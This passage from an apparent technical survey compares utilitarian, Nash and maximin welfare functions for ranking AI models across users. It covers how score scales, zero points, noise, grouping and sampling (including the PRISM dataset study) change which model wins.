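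To bound how many times two models can swap places as *p* falls, we sort both models' scores into one list, cancel any score that appears in both, and label each remaining score with its model. The number of swaps is at most one less than the number of times the label changes. For X and Y, the labels are Y, X, X, Y, Y, X, which change three times, so at most two swaps are possible, and both occur. For A and B, the labels change twice, so they can swap at most once.

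The limit comes from a generalised form of Descartes' rule of signs, which bounds the number of solutions of the equation that sets the two sums of powers equal. One solution is always *p* = 0, so the limit is one less than the number of label changes. Two models can swap fewer times than the limit allows. The models with 2, 2, 20 and 1, 6, 6 also have three label changes but never swap.

### A model that serves everyone equally

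If one model gives every user the same score *c*, its mean, geometric mean and minimum all equal *c*, so it wins on each measure where *c* exceeds its rival's figure. Against B, which has a minimum of 3, a geometric mean of 6.24 and a mean of 6.75, the results are as follows.

| Uniform score *c* | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 3 | B | B | B |
| 3 to 6.24 | B | B | uniform |
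| 6.24 to 6.75 | B | uniform | uniform |
| above 6.75 | uniform | uniform | uniform |

Model C, with *c* = 5, falls in the second row. The third row covers a narrow range of *c* because B's scores are fairly even. Against A, which gives one user a score of 1, that range would be 5.62 to 7.75. The more unequal the rival's scores, the wider the range in which a mediocre but uniform model wins on Nash and maximin but loses on the sum.

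When one of the two models is uniform, the sum and the minimum rank them in opposite orders whenever their totals cross. The totals cross only when *c* is above the rival's minimum and below its mean, so the rival has the higher sum and the uniform model has the higher minimum.

### A few users served extremely well

A few very high scores can raise the sum without helping most users. Suppose the scores are hours of work saved per month. One model saves each of ten users 4 hours, and another saves nine of them 2 hours and the tenth 40. The second model has the higher sum, 58 against 40, but the first has the higher minimum, 4 against 2, and a product about 51 times as high.

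The second model wins on the sum only if the tenth user saves more than 22 hours. It wins on the product only if that user saves more than 2048 hours, which is more than there are in a month, and it cannot win on maximin however much that user saves.

This pattern is harder to produce on a capped scale. On ratings from 1 to 10, a model that scores 2 with nine users and 10 with one totals 28, while a model that scores 4 with all ten totals 40 and wins under all three functions. If the rest stayed at 2, the first model would have to score 10 with more than a quarter of users to win on the sum, and with more than 43 per cent to win on the product.

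### A single zero

A single user at 0 brings the Nash and maximin scores down to 0 but barely changes the sum in a large population. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* points out that the sum is the same whether half the population is at 1 and the other half at 0, or everyone is at 0.5. If everyone gets 0.49 instead of 0.5, the unequal outcome has the higher sum, but the equal one has the higher product and minimum.

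Nash and maximin also cannot separate models that each have a zero. A model that scores 0 for one user in a thousand ties with a model that scores 0 for half of all users. If the zeros are real and not measurement artifacts, only the utilitarian sum reflects this difference.

To avoid taking the logarithm of zero, Do and colleagues add a small positive number to every score, but the size of that number can decide the ranking. Suppose one model gives nine users 10 and one user 0, and a rival gives all ten users 6. The rival has the higher product if the evaluator adds 0.01 to every score, but the first model does if the evaluator adds 0.1.

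### An update that harms a minority

The pattern most relevant to model releases is a small group of badly served users. Suppose an old model gives everyone a 6. A new version gives most users an 8 but drops a share *q* of them to 1. The new version has the higher mean if

$$8(1-q) + 1 \cdot q > 6 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q < \tfrac{2}{7} \approx 28.6\%,$$

and the higher geometric mean if

$$8^{1-q} \cdot 1^{q} > 6 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q < 1 - \frac{\ln 6}{\ln 8} \approx 13.8\%.$$

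The new model's minimum is lower than the old model's if even one user drops to 1. With a thousand users, a utilitarian evaluator would release the update if it harmed up to 285 of them, a Nash evaluator if it harmed up to 138, and a maximin evaluator only if it harmed none. If it harmed 286 or more, the old model would dominate the new one and all three evaluators would reject the update.

The two thresholds depend on how many improved users offset one harmed user under each function. Under the sum, a harmed user loses five points and an improved user gains two, so the number is 2.5. Under the product, a harmed user's score falls to a sixth and an improved user's rises by a third, so the number is about 6.2, because ln 6 is about 6.2 times ln(4/3).

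If the harmed users get *h* instead of 1, the same steps give

$$q < \frac{2}{8-h} \ \text{ for the sum}, \qquad q < \frac{\ln(8/6)}{\ln(8/h)} \ \text{ for the product}.$$

| Score of harmed users | Largest share harmed, sum | Largest share harmed, product | Largest share harmed, minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40.0% | 29.3% | none |
| 1 | 28.6% | 13.8% | none |
| 0.1 | 25.3% | 6.6% | none |
| 0 | 25.0% | none | none |

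Lowering the harmed users' scores from 1 to 0.1 takes less than a point from each of them, so the utilitarian threshold falls only slightly, and it can never fall below 25 per cent. The Nash threshold halves, because the same drop divides their scores by ten. The gap between the two thresholds is therefore widest when an update fails some users almost completely. When the update leaves the harmed users at 3, the thresholds are much closer in relative terms, and fewer updates produce a reversal between the sum and the product.

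Maximin gives the same answer in every row, since any score below 6 lowers the minimum. It would reject an update that moved one user in a million from 6 to 5.9 and everyone else from 6 to 8. Power means with a negative exponent are less absolute. For any *p* other than 0, the threshold is

$$q < \frac{8^{p} - 6^{p}}{8^{p} - h^{p}}.$$

With the harmed users at 1, an evaluator with *p* = −1 would accept the update only if it harmed fewer than about 4.8 per cent of users. The limit falls to 1.2 per cent at *p* = −2 and to about one user in ten thousand at *p* = −5.

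## How far do the rankings depend on the scale of the scores?

Users scored models A, B and C from 1 to 10, but could have given the same answers on a scale from 0 to 9. Recoding the scores this way changes the Nash ranking, even though it doesn't change how well any model served any user.

### Moving the zero point

Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change how the models rank by sum or by minimum, because with four users every sum rises by four times the constant and every minimum rises by the constant. The ranking by product can change, because the products change by different proportions.

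| Added to every score | A's product | B's product | C's product | Nash order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5184 | 4950 | 2401 | A, B, C |
| 0 | 1000 | 1512 | 625 | B, A, C |
| −1 | 0 | 672 | 256 | B, C, A |
| −2.9 | −680 | 12.8 | 19.4 | C, B, A |

Subtracting 1 from every score gives a scale from 0 to 9. User 4's score under A becomes 0, which makes A's product 0 and drops A to last place. Adding 2 to every score puts A first and makes the product rank the models in the same order as the sum. Subtracting 2.9 gives the maximin order, but user 4's score under A falls below zero, which makes A's product negative.

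These are the same four orders that the power mean produced as *p* fell from 1. An evaluator who has chosen the Nash score can therefore still get any of them by moving the zero point. A and B swap places when the added constant passes about 1.53, and A and C swap when the evaluator subtracts about 0.53.

A large enough constant always makes the product rank models as the sum does, except where sums tie. For a constant *c* much larger than the scores, the logarithm of the product is

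$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln(c+u_i) = n\ln c + \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i - \frac{1}{2c^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i^2 + \dots$$

The term $n \ln c$ is the same for every model. The next term is the sum of the scores divided by $c$, and all later terms shrink faster as $c$ grows, so the sums decide the order when $c$ is large. If two sums are equal, the model with the more even scores ranks higher because its sum of squares is lower. A rise from 1 to 3 triples a score, but with 100 added it becomes a rise from 101 to 103, which is only 2 per cent and about the same as any other two-point gain near 100. With 100 added to every score, the geometric means of A, B and C exceed 100 by 7.68, 6.73 and 5, close to the original means of 7.75, 6.75 and 5.

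### Changing one user's unit

Now suppose user 4's scores come from a different form that records them out of 100, and nobody converts them. All of user 4's scores are then ten times as high.

| Model | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 | User 4 | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 10,000 | **10** |
| B | 9 | 8 | 7 | 30 | 54 | **15,120** | 7 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 50 | **65** | 6250 | 5 |

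The utilitarian order reverses from A, B, C to C, B, A, and the maximin order reverses from C, B, A to A, B, C. The Nash order stays B, A, C because every model's product is multiplied by ten.

The two rankings reverse for opposite reasons. Larger scores give user 4 more weight in the sum, so the model that serves user 4 best moves to the top. Under maximin, larger scores make user 4 look well off, so another user now has the lowest score and user 4 no longer affects the ranking.

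A smaller factor can make the utilitarian and maximin rankings agree. If the evaluator multiplies user 4's scores by 4, the sums for A, B and C are 34, 36 and 35, and the minimums are 4, 7 and 5. Both functions then rank the models B, C, A, while Nash ranks them B, A, C. For any factor between 3 and 4.5, all three functions put B first.

In these examples, the numbers change while the users' experience stays the same. The philosopher Jacob Nebel distinguishes real changes in well-being from changes in the unit that represents it, and only the second kind should leave a ranking unchanged. If user 4 really became ten times better off under every model, an evaluator might have good reason to change the ranking.

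### Stretching every user's scores from 0 to 1

A common remedy for mismatched scales is to rescale each user's column so that the user's lowest score becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

$$u_i' = \frac{u_i - \text{lowest score from user } i}{\text{highest score from user } i - \text{lowest score from user } i}.$$

D'Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, call this a Kaplan normalisation, after the person who suggested it to the economist Kenneth Arrow. Adding up the normalised scores gives a rule known as relative utilitarianism. On the original table it produces these scores:

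| Model | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 | User 4 | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | **3** | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 2.3 | **0.096** | **0.4** |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

After normalisation, A and C each have a Nash score of 0, because each is some user's least favourite model. B replaces C as the maximin winner. Every user gave C a 5, the highest minimum in the original table, but 5 was the lowest score that users 1 to 3 gave any model, so normalisation turns it into a 0. The normalised minimum measures how far a model falls short of each user's best alternative, rather than how badly off the user is.

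The normalised scores of two models also depend on which other models are in the table. Suppose model E scores 6, 6 and 2 with three users, and model F scores 5, 5 and 10. If the table contains only these two, each user's preferred model gets a 1 and the other gets a 0, so the sum counts votes and E wins by 2 to 1. The product and the minimum are 0 for both models, as they always are when each of two models is preferred by at least one user. Adding model G, which scores 1 with every user, raises F from 0 to 0.8 for users 1 and 2, because F's score is much closer to E's than to G's. The sums become 2.11 for E and 2.6 for F, so adding a model that every user considers worst changes the winner from E to F.

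Arrow raised this objection to relative utilitarianism. D'Aspremont and Gevers think it is weaker if the options already include the worst imaginable outcome for each person, since no later addition could then lower anyone's minimum. An evaluator of AI models could get a similar effect by having every user score two fixed references, such as an empty answer and an expert's answer, and setting those scores to 0 and 1. A model that a user rated below the empty answer would still get a negative score.

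### Which rescalings leave each ranking unchanged

The following changes leave the models in the same order for any positive factors *b* and *b*ᵢ, any constants *a*ᵢ, and any increasing function *φ*.

| Function | Harmless change to user *i*'s scores | What users must have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | $u_i \to a_i + b\,u_i$ | a unit |
| Nash | $u_i \to b_i\,u_i$, with all scores positive | a meaningful zero, but no unit |
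| Maximin | $u_i \to \varphi(u_i)$, the same *φ* for all | levels |

Separate constants do not change the utilitarian order, because each *a*ᵢ adds the same amount to every model's sum. Separate units do not change the Nash order, because each *b*ᵢ multiplies every model's product by the same factor. Applying the same increasing function to every score keeps the maximin order, because it never changes which of two scores is lower. For example, replacing every score in the original table with its logarithm leaves the maximin order at C, B, A but changes the utilitarian order to B, A, C, which is the Nash order.

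Economists have also proved the converse, that each kind of comparison between people leads to a particular welfare function. These results start from Arrow's impossibility theorem. Arrow proved that a rule using only each person's ranking cannot meet four conditions at once: it works for every possible set of individual rankings, compares two options without regard to any others, follows unanimous preferences and has no dictator.

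Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, credits Amartya Sen's 1970 book with the idea of relaxing the limit on information instead of the other conditions. Sen showed that measuring the size of each person's gains and losses does not help if they cannot be compared with other people's. Roberts explains that this is because comparing two differences for one person, such as the step from *x* to *y* against the step from *x* to *z*, takes at least three options, but the rule may look at only two at a time. Per-user normalisation avoids Arrow's conclusion by breaking this condition, which is why model G could determine whether E or F ranked higher.

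If people's gains and losses are comparable but their levels are not, the remaining rules are weighted sums, a result that Roberts attributes to a 1977 paper by d'Aspremont and Gevers. Treating everyone alike then makes the weights equal. The later survey by d'Aspremont and Gevers gives a short proof, which they credit to the mathematician John Milnor. With equal weights, a model that scores 9 and 1 with two users ties with one that scores 5 and 5, because both sums are 10.

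1. Sort both lists, which is allowed because the rule treats users alike. They become (1, 9) and (5, 5).
2. In each position, subtract the lower of the two scores from both, which is allowed because each user's zero is arbitrary. This leaves (0, 4) and (4, 0).
3. Sort again. Both lists are now (0, 4), so the rule has to rank the two models equally.

The same steps show that any two lists with equal sums tie. If one model's sum is higher, the evaluator can subtract the same amount from each of its scores until the sums match. The reduced scores tie with the rival's, and the original scores are better for every user than the reduced ones, so the original model must rank above its rival. An evaluator who lets each user's scale have its own zero therefore can't prefer (5, 5) to (9, 1) on grounds of equality.

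Roberts reports that if only levels are comparable, a rule that treats people alike has to judge each option by the score at one fixed position in the sorted list, such as the lowest or the median. If the rule must also meet a mild fairness condition, giving worse-off people at least as much weight as better-off ones, that position has to be the lowest. D'Aspremont and Gevers instead arrive at leximin, because they require, among other things, that a gain for one person with no loss for anyone else always counts as an improvement.

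The corresponding theorem for Nash follows from the one for the sum by taking logarithms. Multiplying each user's scores by a different factor adds a different constant to their logarithms, so a rule whose ranking is unaffected by these factors must use a weighted sum of the logarithms. The theorem assumes that the scores are positive and that small changes in them cannot cause jumps in the ranking. If the rule also treats users equally, the weights are equal, and the ranking is the same as ranking by the product of the scores.

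Nash therefore needs less information than the other two functions in one respect, because it doesn't require a common unit, but more in another, because it requires a meaningful zero. Comparing users' levels and differences doesn't fix a zero, so Nash can fail even when both are fully comparable. Roberts shows how the lack of a zero restricts a welfare function. Suppose an evaluator judges (10, 10) and (8, 14) equally good. If only levels and differences carry meaning, halving or doubling the distances from 10 cannot matter, so (9, 12) and (6, 18) must be just as good. Doubling the loss must therefore exactly double the gain needed to offset it. Under Nash, starting from (10, 10), a loss of 2 requires a gain of 2.5, but a loss of 4 requires a gain of about 6.7 rather than 5.

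These theorems start from the information the evaluator treats as meaningful, which can include comparisons between people that the data lack. Roberts stresses that an evaluator may be able to estimate these comparisons. With AI models, every user could rate the same few reference answers, which would show who uses the scale strictly.

### What common kinds of data can support

The three functions need different things from the data, and few evaluations supply all of them.

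| Kind of score | Utilitarian | Nash | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours saved, tasks completed | if a unit matters equally to all | yes, if nobody is at or below 0 | if equal amounts mean equal welfare |
| Ratings from 1 to 7 | if a step means the same to all | only with a chosen zero | if each label means the same to all |
| Win rates against a pool | as a count of votes | only relative to the pool | no |
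| Bradley-Terry scores | if decisive choices show strong preferences | no | no |
| Rewards standardised per user | only if all users get equal spread by design | no | no |
| Scores with negative values | yes, with a common unit | no | yes, with common levels |

Amounts such as hours saved have a real zero, since saving no time is 0 in any unit. Nebel's *Extensive measurement in social choice* describes the standard way to build such a scale, which is to compare things that can be combined so that their measures add. Two saved hours and three saved hours make five, but points of satisfaction do not combine in the same way.

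Ratings from 1 to 7 have a lowest label but usually no label that means zero. If model H gets a 7 and a 1 from two users and model I gets a 3 and a 2, their Nash products are 7 and 6. Coding the same answers from 0 to 6 gives products of 0 and 2, so the winner changes from H to I. Coding them from −3 to 3 is worse, because a model that both users give the lowest rating has a product of (−3) × (−3) = 9 and ranks above I, which has (−1) × (−2) = 2.

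Strict raters can change both the Nash and maximin rankings. Suppose user 4 in the original table gives every model two points less than other users would for the same experience. Correcting this raises user 4's scores to 3, 5 and 7. The utilitarian order stays the same. The products become 3000, 2520 and 875, so Nash now ranks A first, and the minimums become 3, 5 and 5, so B and C now tie under maximin. An evaluator who suspects that raters differ in strictness, but that a one-point difference means the same to all of them, can rely on the sum far more than on the product or the minimum.

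Win rates don't measure how well the models serve a user. If a user compares every pair of models and ties count as half, that user's average win rate across the models is always one half, whether every model serves the user well or every model fails them. In the original table, A's win rates against the other two models are 1, 1, 1 and 0 for users 1 to 4, B's are all 0.5, and C's are 0, 0, 0 and 1. B wins under maximin, and it would still win if user 4's scores for A, B and C were 9, 9.5 and 10, because user 4 would still rank the models in the same order.

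Adding up win rates amounts to Borda's voting method, which counts how many rivals each option beats for each voter. D'Aspremont and Gevers criticise it with an example of three selfish people dividing a cake. In every available division, the first person gets less than a third and the other two split the rest evenly. Borda's method then always ranks a division higher if it gives the first person less, because two people gain and one loses. D'Aspremont and Gevers consider the method a decent voting procedure but not a way to judge whether outcomes are fair, and the same reservation applies to a sum of win rates.

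Like Zhong and colleagues' method, the Bradley-Terry model turns pairwise votes into scores, written *θ*, whose differences determine the chance of winning:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)}}.$$

A difference of 1 between two scores gives the higher-scoring model a 73 per cent chance of winning wherever the scores lie, so the votes cannot determine where zero is on the scale. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) sets the zero by making the scores add up to 0, so some must be negative unless all are 0. Zhong and colleagues choose a constant that makes all rewards positive, and this choice therefore also affects how the Nash score treats inequality.

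Fitting scores separately for each user gives each user a separate zero. If the original scores came from such a fit, centring each user's scores on 0 would change the sums for A, B and C to 5, 1 and −6, leaving A four points ahead of B and B seven ahead of C. The minimums would become −2, −0.33 and −3, changing the maximin order from C, B, A to B, A, C. Of the three rules, only the sum gives a ranking that doesn't depend on where each user's zero is set. The sum's unit is also questionable, because the gaps between a user's scores reflect how consistently that user chooses. Someone who always picks the shorter answer, without caring much about length, produces larger gaps than someone who hesitates over answers that matter a great deal.

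Some software reports the same model in another form. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025), which has language models compare research proposals, fits positive strengths $s_i$ for which the chance that *i* beats *j* is $s_i/(s_i+s_j)$. Multiplying all strengths by the same factor changes no probability, so the researchers scale them to add up to 1. Each strength is $e^{\theta_i}$ times a common factor. If an evaluator fits strengths for each user and multiplies them across users, the product ranks the models exactly as the sum of the *θ* scores does. The same ranking therefore counts as Nash if the software reports strengths and as utilitarian if it reports *θ* scores.

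Standardising centres each set of scores and then divides it by its standard deviation. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which trains software-engineering agents, does this within each task, and notes that the fitted scores describe relative preferences within a task, not quality on a scale shared across tasks. If an evaluator standardises within each user instead, every user's scores have an average of 0 and the same spread, so a user who scores three models 5.0, 5.1 and 5.2 gets the same numbers as one who scores them 1, 3 and 5. Adding the standardised scores gives a nearly indifferent user as much influence as one for whom the choice matters.

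### Negative scores and losses

No replacement for the product can handle negative scores while ignoring each user's unit. With two users, the scores (100, −1) and (1, −100) differ only in the users' units, so a rule that ignores units must rank both pairs above a model that scores (0, 0), both below it, or both level with it. If it ranks both above, then any gain to user 1 outweighs any loss to user 2, regardless of size. Weymark and Tsui (1997), in *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*, prove a general version for continuous rules. Weighted products are the only such rules that follow unanimous preferences when all scores are positive, but if scores can take any value, the only ones that do so follow a single user and ignore everyone else.

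An evaluator has to convert losses, such as error rates, into scores before applying a welfare function, and *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* argues that no conversion is clearly neutral. The obvious conversion is to subtract each loss from a constant. When losses have no upper limit, no constant is large enough to keep every possible score positive, and the choice of constant can change the ranking even for the losses actually observed. Suppose one model has losses of 1 and 9 for two users, and another has losses of 6 and 6. Subtracting from 10 gives Nash products of 9 and 16, so the second model ranks higher. Subtracting from 100 gives 9009 and 8836, so the first model ranks higher.

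Multiplying the losses and choosing the lowest product would be worse still. Error rates of 1 and 40 per cent have a lower product than 10 and 30 per cent, so this rule favours a model that is nearly perfect for one user over a model that does better for the worse-off user. Multiplying the accuracies and choosing the highest product gives the opposite result, since 0.99 × 0.60 is less than 0.90 × 0.70.

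### Choosing a zero point

The table below applies five possible zero points to the original scores. The old model is an invented predecessor that scored 4, 4, 4 and 2.

| Zero point | A's product | B's product | C's product | Nash order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten points below 0 on the scale | 88,000 | 75,582 | 50,625 | A, B, C |
| 0 on the scale | 1000 | 1512 | 625 | B, A, C |
| The lowest rating, 1 | 0 | 672 | 256 | B, C, A |
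| Each user's lowest score in the table | 0 | 48 | 0 | B, then A and C tied |
| Each user's score under the old model | not ranked | 60 | 3 | B, C |

Measuring scores from each user's lowest, as *GT-HarmBench* does with its players' payoffs, keeps the ranking the same when a constant is added to all of one user's scores. But every model that is some user's least favourite then gets a 0 from that user, and adding a new model can change the zero point. *Multi-User Dueling Bandits* (Ahmed and Ghasemi, 2026) instead measures from each user's favourite, giving an option 1 if it is the favourite and 0 if it never beats the favourite. This zero point also depends on which options are available.

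Nash's approach to bargaining measures gains over an existing outcome. This makes the zero and the unit of each user's scale irrelevant, because subtracting the old score cancels any added constant, and changing a user's unit multiplies every model's product by the same factor. However, the comparison of any two models then depends on the old model. The ranking is also incomplete, as d'Aspremont and Gevers point out, because it includes only the options that everyone strictly prefers to the starting point. Model A is left out of the table because it would lower user 4's score from 2 to 1.

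Roberts describes a cleaner solution, in which the evaluator sets 0 at an independent norm that everyone's welfare can be compared with. D'Aspremont and Gevers similarly mention a worst outcome, possibly one that could never occur, as a natural zero. Adding or removing a model doesn't change either zero, but someone has to decide what the norm or the worst outcome is.

Because one user at 0 makes the whole product 0, zero should mark an outcome so bad that the evaluator would refuse it for a single user, however much others gained. In bargaining, zero gain is a sensible place to put it, since a party that gains nothing has no reason to sign. Users of an AI model have no such veto, and someone who gains nothing from an update may be content with the service they already had. It would be better to set zero at a model failing at everything a user asks than at it failing to improve on last year's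 model.

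## How do sampling, noise and grouping affect the rankings?

The examples so far treated every user score as exact, but real scores are estimates from a handful of prompts, and the same person might rate the same answer 6 one day and 8 another. These errors tend to cancel when an evaluator adds up the scores, but they lower the minimum and, to a lesser extent, the Nash score. A ranking can therefore depend on how many people the evaluator tested and whether they were scored individually or in groups.

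### Why the lowest score falls as users are added

Suppose every user's true score for a model is 7, and each recorded score has a normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The true minimum is 7, but the recorded minimum is the score with the most negative error, so it tends to fall as the number of users grows. The expected recorded minimum is about 5.5 with 10 users, 4.5 with 100 and 3.8 with 1,000. The expected mean is 7 in all three cases.

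Noise can't bias the recorded minimum upward, even when users' true scores differ, because the recorded minimum is never higher than the recorded score of the user who is truly worst off, and that user's score is correct on average.

A model can lose under maximin only because the evaluator tested it on more people. Suppose a rival's true score is 6 for every user, and the evaluator tests the rival on 10 users and the better model on 1,000. The rival's lowest measured score would be about 4.5 on average, compared with 3.8 for the better model. The rival would win about 85 per cent of these comparisons, although the other model is better for every user.

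Testing both models on the same number of users removes this advantage, but noise still most reduces the maximin scores of even-handed models, which maximin is supposed to favour. Model C from the four-user example scores 5 with everyone, so any of its four users could have the lowest recorded score. Model B scores 9, 8, 7 and 3, so only the user at 3 is likely to have the lowest. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, C's expected minimum drops from 5 to about 4, while B's stays at about 3. With a standard deviation of 2, C's lead shrinks to about 0.1.

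*Stylized Meta-Album* (2025), a benchmark for image classifiers, shows the problem with groups instead of users. It crosses *K* kinds of content with *K* visual styles, which gives *K*² groups. As *K* rose, accuracy on the worst group fell to nearly zero on some datasets, even though overall accuracy stayed relatively high. Some groups may really have been harder, so noise may not explain the whole drop. The paper's formula for the drop, $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$ with *n* groups, is a large-*n* approximation that overstates it at realistic sizes. For 100 groups, it gives 3.0 standard deviations instead of the correct 2.5.

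### The smaller bias in the Nash score

For the Nash score, write a recorded score as $u + e$, where *u* is the true score and *e* is an error with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. If the error is small compared with the score,

$$\ln(u+e) \approx \ln u + \frac{e}{u} - \frac{e^2}{2u^2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathbb{E}[\ln(u+e)] \approx \ln u - \frac{\sigma^2}{2u^2}.$$

The middle term averages to zero, so the bias comes from the last term. With a true score of 7 and a standard deviation of 1, the bias in the logarithm is about 0.01, which lowers the geometric mean from 7 to about 6.93. Adding users doesn't increase the bias. Collecting more ratings from each user reduces it, because averaging four independent ratings cuts the variance, and therefore the bias, to a quarter.

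The bias is larger for low scores. With the same error, it is about twelve times as large for a user at 2 as for a user at 7, so noise lowers the score more for a model that serves some users badly. The raw product is correct on average if the errors are independent, but that average depends on a few very high results. With many users, the product is too low more often than not.

Sampling error causes much more serious trouble when a group's score is near zero. *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* considers two groups, one that a system always serves successfully and one that it serves with probability *p*. The Nash score, which is the geometric mean, is √*p*. If *p* is 0.01, the true Nash score is 0.1, but a test with 100 attempts for the second group has a 37 per cent chance of recording no successes, which gives a score of 0. The arithmetic mean would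 fall only from 0.505 to 0.5. An evaluator would need about 300 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one success.

Giving the second group less weight makes this even harder. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the score is $p^{0.1}$, so a success rate of one in 10,000 scores about 0.40 and a success rate of zero scores 0. Telling the two apart takes about 30,000 attempts. The paper proves that no fixed number of samples is enough for every choice of weights and success rates.

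### Scoring groups instead of individuals

Averaging scores within groups reduces noise but hides inequality inside each group. Consider two new models, D and E (unrelated to the earlier models with those letters), and two groups of two users. The groups' scores are (9, 1) and (5, 5) for D, and (4, 4) and (6, 6) for E.

| Scored on | D | E | Sums, D and E | Products, D and E | Minimums, D and E |
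|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group means | 5, 5 | 4, 6 | 10, 10 | **25**, 24 | **5**, 4 |
| Individuals | 9, 1, 5, 5 | 4, 4, 6, 6 | 20, 20 | 225, **576** | 1, **4** |

Nash and maximin both rank D above E when applied to group means, but E above D when applied to individual scores. D and E have equal sums either way. A group mean is a utilitarian score for the group, so applying Nash or maximin to group means penalizes inequality between groups but not within them.

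The result also depends on how users are grouped. If the first user from each group forms one new group and the second user from each forms another, D's group means become 7 and 3 and E's become 5 and 5. E now ranks above D under Nash and maximin on group means as well. An evaluator who groups ratings by age may therefore get a different winner from one who groups the same ratings by country.

Averaging scores by group can change the utilitarian ranking unless the groups are equally large or the evaluator weights them by size. Suppose 90 users belong to one group and 10 to another. Model A averages 6 with the large group and 4 with the small one, for a total of 580. Model B averages 5 and 7, for a total of 520. The unweighted averages of the group means are 5 for A and 6 for B, so B ranks first even though A has the higher total.

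Averaging each user's conversations first can reverse a ranking in the same way. If the two groups above are two users with two conversations each, then under Nash and maximin, averaging favours D and scoring every conversation separately favours E. Averaging first makes sense if a good conversation can make up for a bad one with the same person, but less so if the bad one does lasting harm, for example by giving the wrong dose of a medicine.

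An evaluator worried about such harm might score each user by their worst conversation, but this brings back the bias of the minimum, because someone with fifty conversations has had more chances of a bad one than someone with two. *How to Measure Your App* (2020) found a similar effect in mobile app performance, where high percentiles are a user's slowest experiences. In its simulations, estimates of these percentiles were too low for users with very few recorded events. The paper warns that comparisons can mislead if one version of an app changes how many events users record. A chatbot that people enjoy enough to use more often would likewise look worse on worst-conversation scores.

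Some datasets don't record who gave which rating, so an evaluator has to pool people. Suppose half of all users like a model's answers on medicine and half like its answers on law. If the same half likes both, half of the users get two good answers and the rest get none. If opposite halves like them, everyone gets one. The sum of users' scores is the same in both cases, but the product and the minimum are zero only in the first. An evaluator with one rating per person can't tell which case applies.

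Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features, and that the evaluator can choose which answers to compare. One comparison per person is then enough to find the answer with the highest average utility, but not to learn how widely utilities vary. Two comparisons per person, from enough people, reveal the whole distribution. An evaluator who wants more than a utilitarian score therefore has to ask at least some people for two comparisons and record which comparisons came from the same person, or collect more detail, such as how strong each preference is.

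### Who gets to choose the model: the PRISM case study

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, tested how the people sampled affect which model is chosen. In late 2023, they recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk to 21 language models, all since superseded. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, and participants rated the answers on a slider, which the software recorded as a score from 1 to 100.

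In their third case study, the researchers tested what would happen if a small sample of people picked one model for everybody. They repeatedly drew random samples of 10, 20, 50 and 100 people from participants chosen to match the US census. They also drew samples of 100 from only the men, only the white people and only those aged 45 or over. They then measured how well each sample's favourite model served the whole US group and its non-male, non-white and under-45 members.

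The study uses two measures of welfare. MEANRATING averages each person's ratings of a model's opening answers, then averages across people. MEANCHOICE is the average likelihood that a person who sees the model rates it highest in the opening turn. MEANCHOICE doesn't require people to use the rating scale in the same way.

Smaller samples of people were more likely to pick a model with lower average welfare. Samples from a single group tended to pick models that served people outside that group less well. The US population as a whole did worse when only men chose than when a representative sample of 100 people chose.

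More surprisingly, the samples of white participants appeared to give higher average welfare across the whole population than representative samples of the same size, but non-white participants were worse off on average. Both welfare measures are averages, so the researchers did not compute Nash or maximin scores. Still, the two averages favour different sampling methods, and an evaluator who saw only the population average would not notice that non-white participants were worse off.

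Kirk and colleagues repeated the analysis for the UK with similar results, but they are cautious about the findings. The rebalanced US sample has only 230 people, so its minority subgroups are small. The groups also talked about different things, and the data don't show whether they wanted different answers or just asked different questions. A maximin ranking from these data would have another weakness. The average participant rated only 14 of the 21 models, so each model's lowest score would come from a different set of people.

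Enlarging a biased sample doesn't remove the bias. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, drew samples from PRISM in which answers that participants had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as the others. As the samples grew, the error in estimated average satisfaction persisted while the confidence intervals narrowed, so the intervals contained the true value less and less often.

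### Estimating scores for small groups

Small groups are common even in large datasets. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) uses as an example a diabetes dataset in which almost half of the groups defined by several characteristics at once have fewer than 25 people. The standard error of a group's average is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the group's size, so it is about twice as large for a group of 25 as for a group of 100. Under maximin, a small group can decide the ranking because its score is the least certain.

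Shrinkage addresses this by pulling each group's estimate towards a prediction based on the other groups, and pulling harder when the group has little data. In the standard version, the Fay-Herriot model, the new estimate is

$$\gamma_g \times \text{(group's own average)} + (1-\gamma_g) \times \text{(prediction)}, \qquad \gamma_g = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + d_g},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the groups' true scores around their predictions and $d_g$ is the sampling variance of group *g*'s average. If all groups truly score 7, $\sigma^2$ is 0 and every estimate moves to the common average, which removes the false minimum of 4.5.

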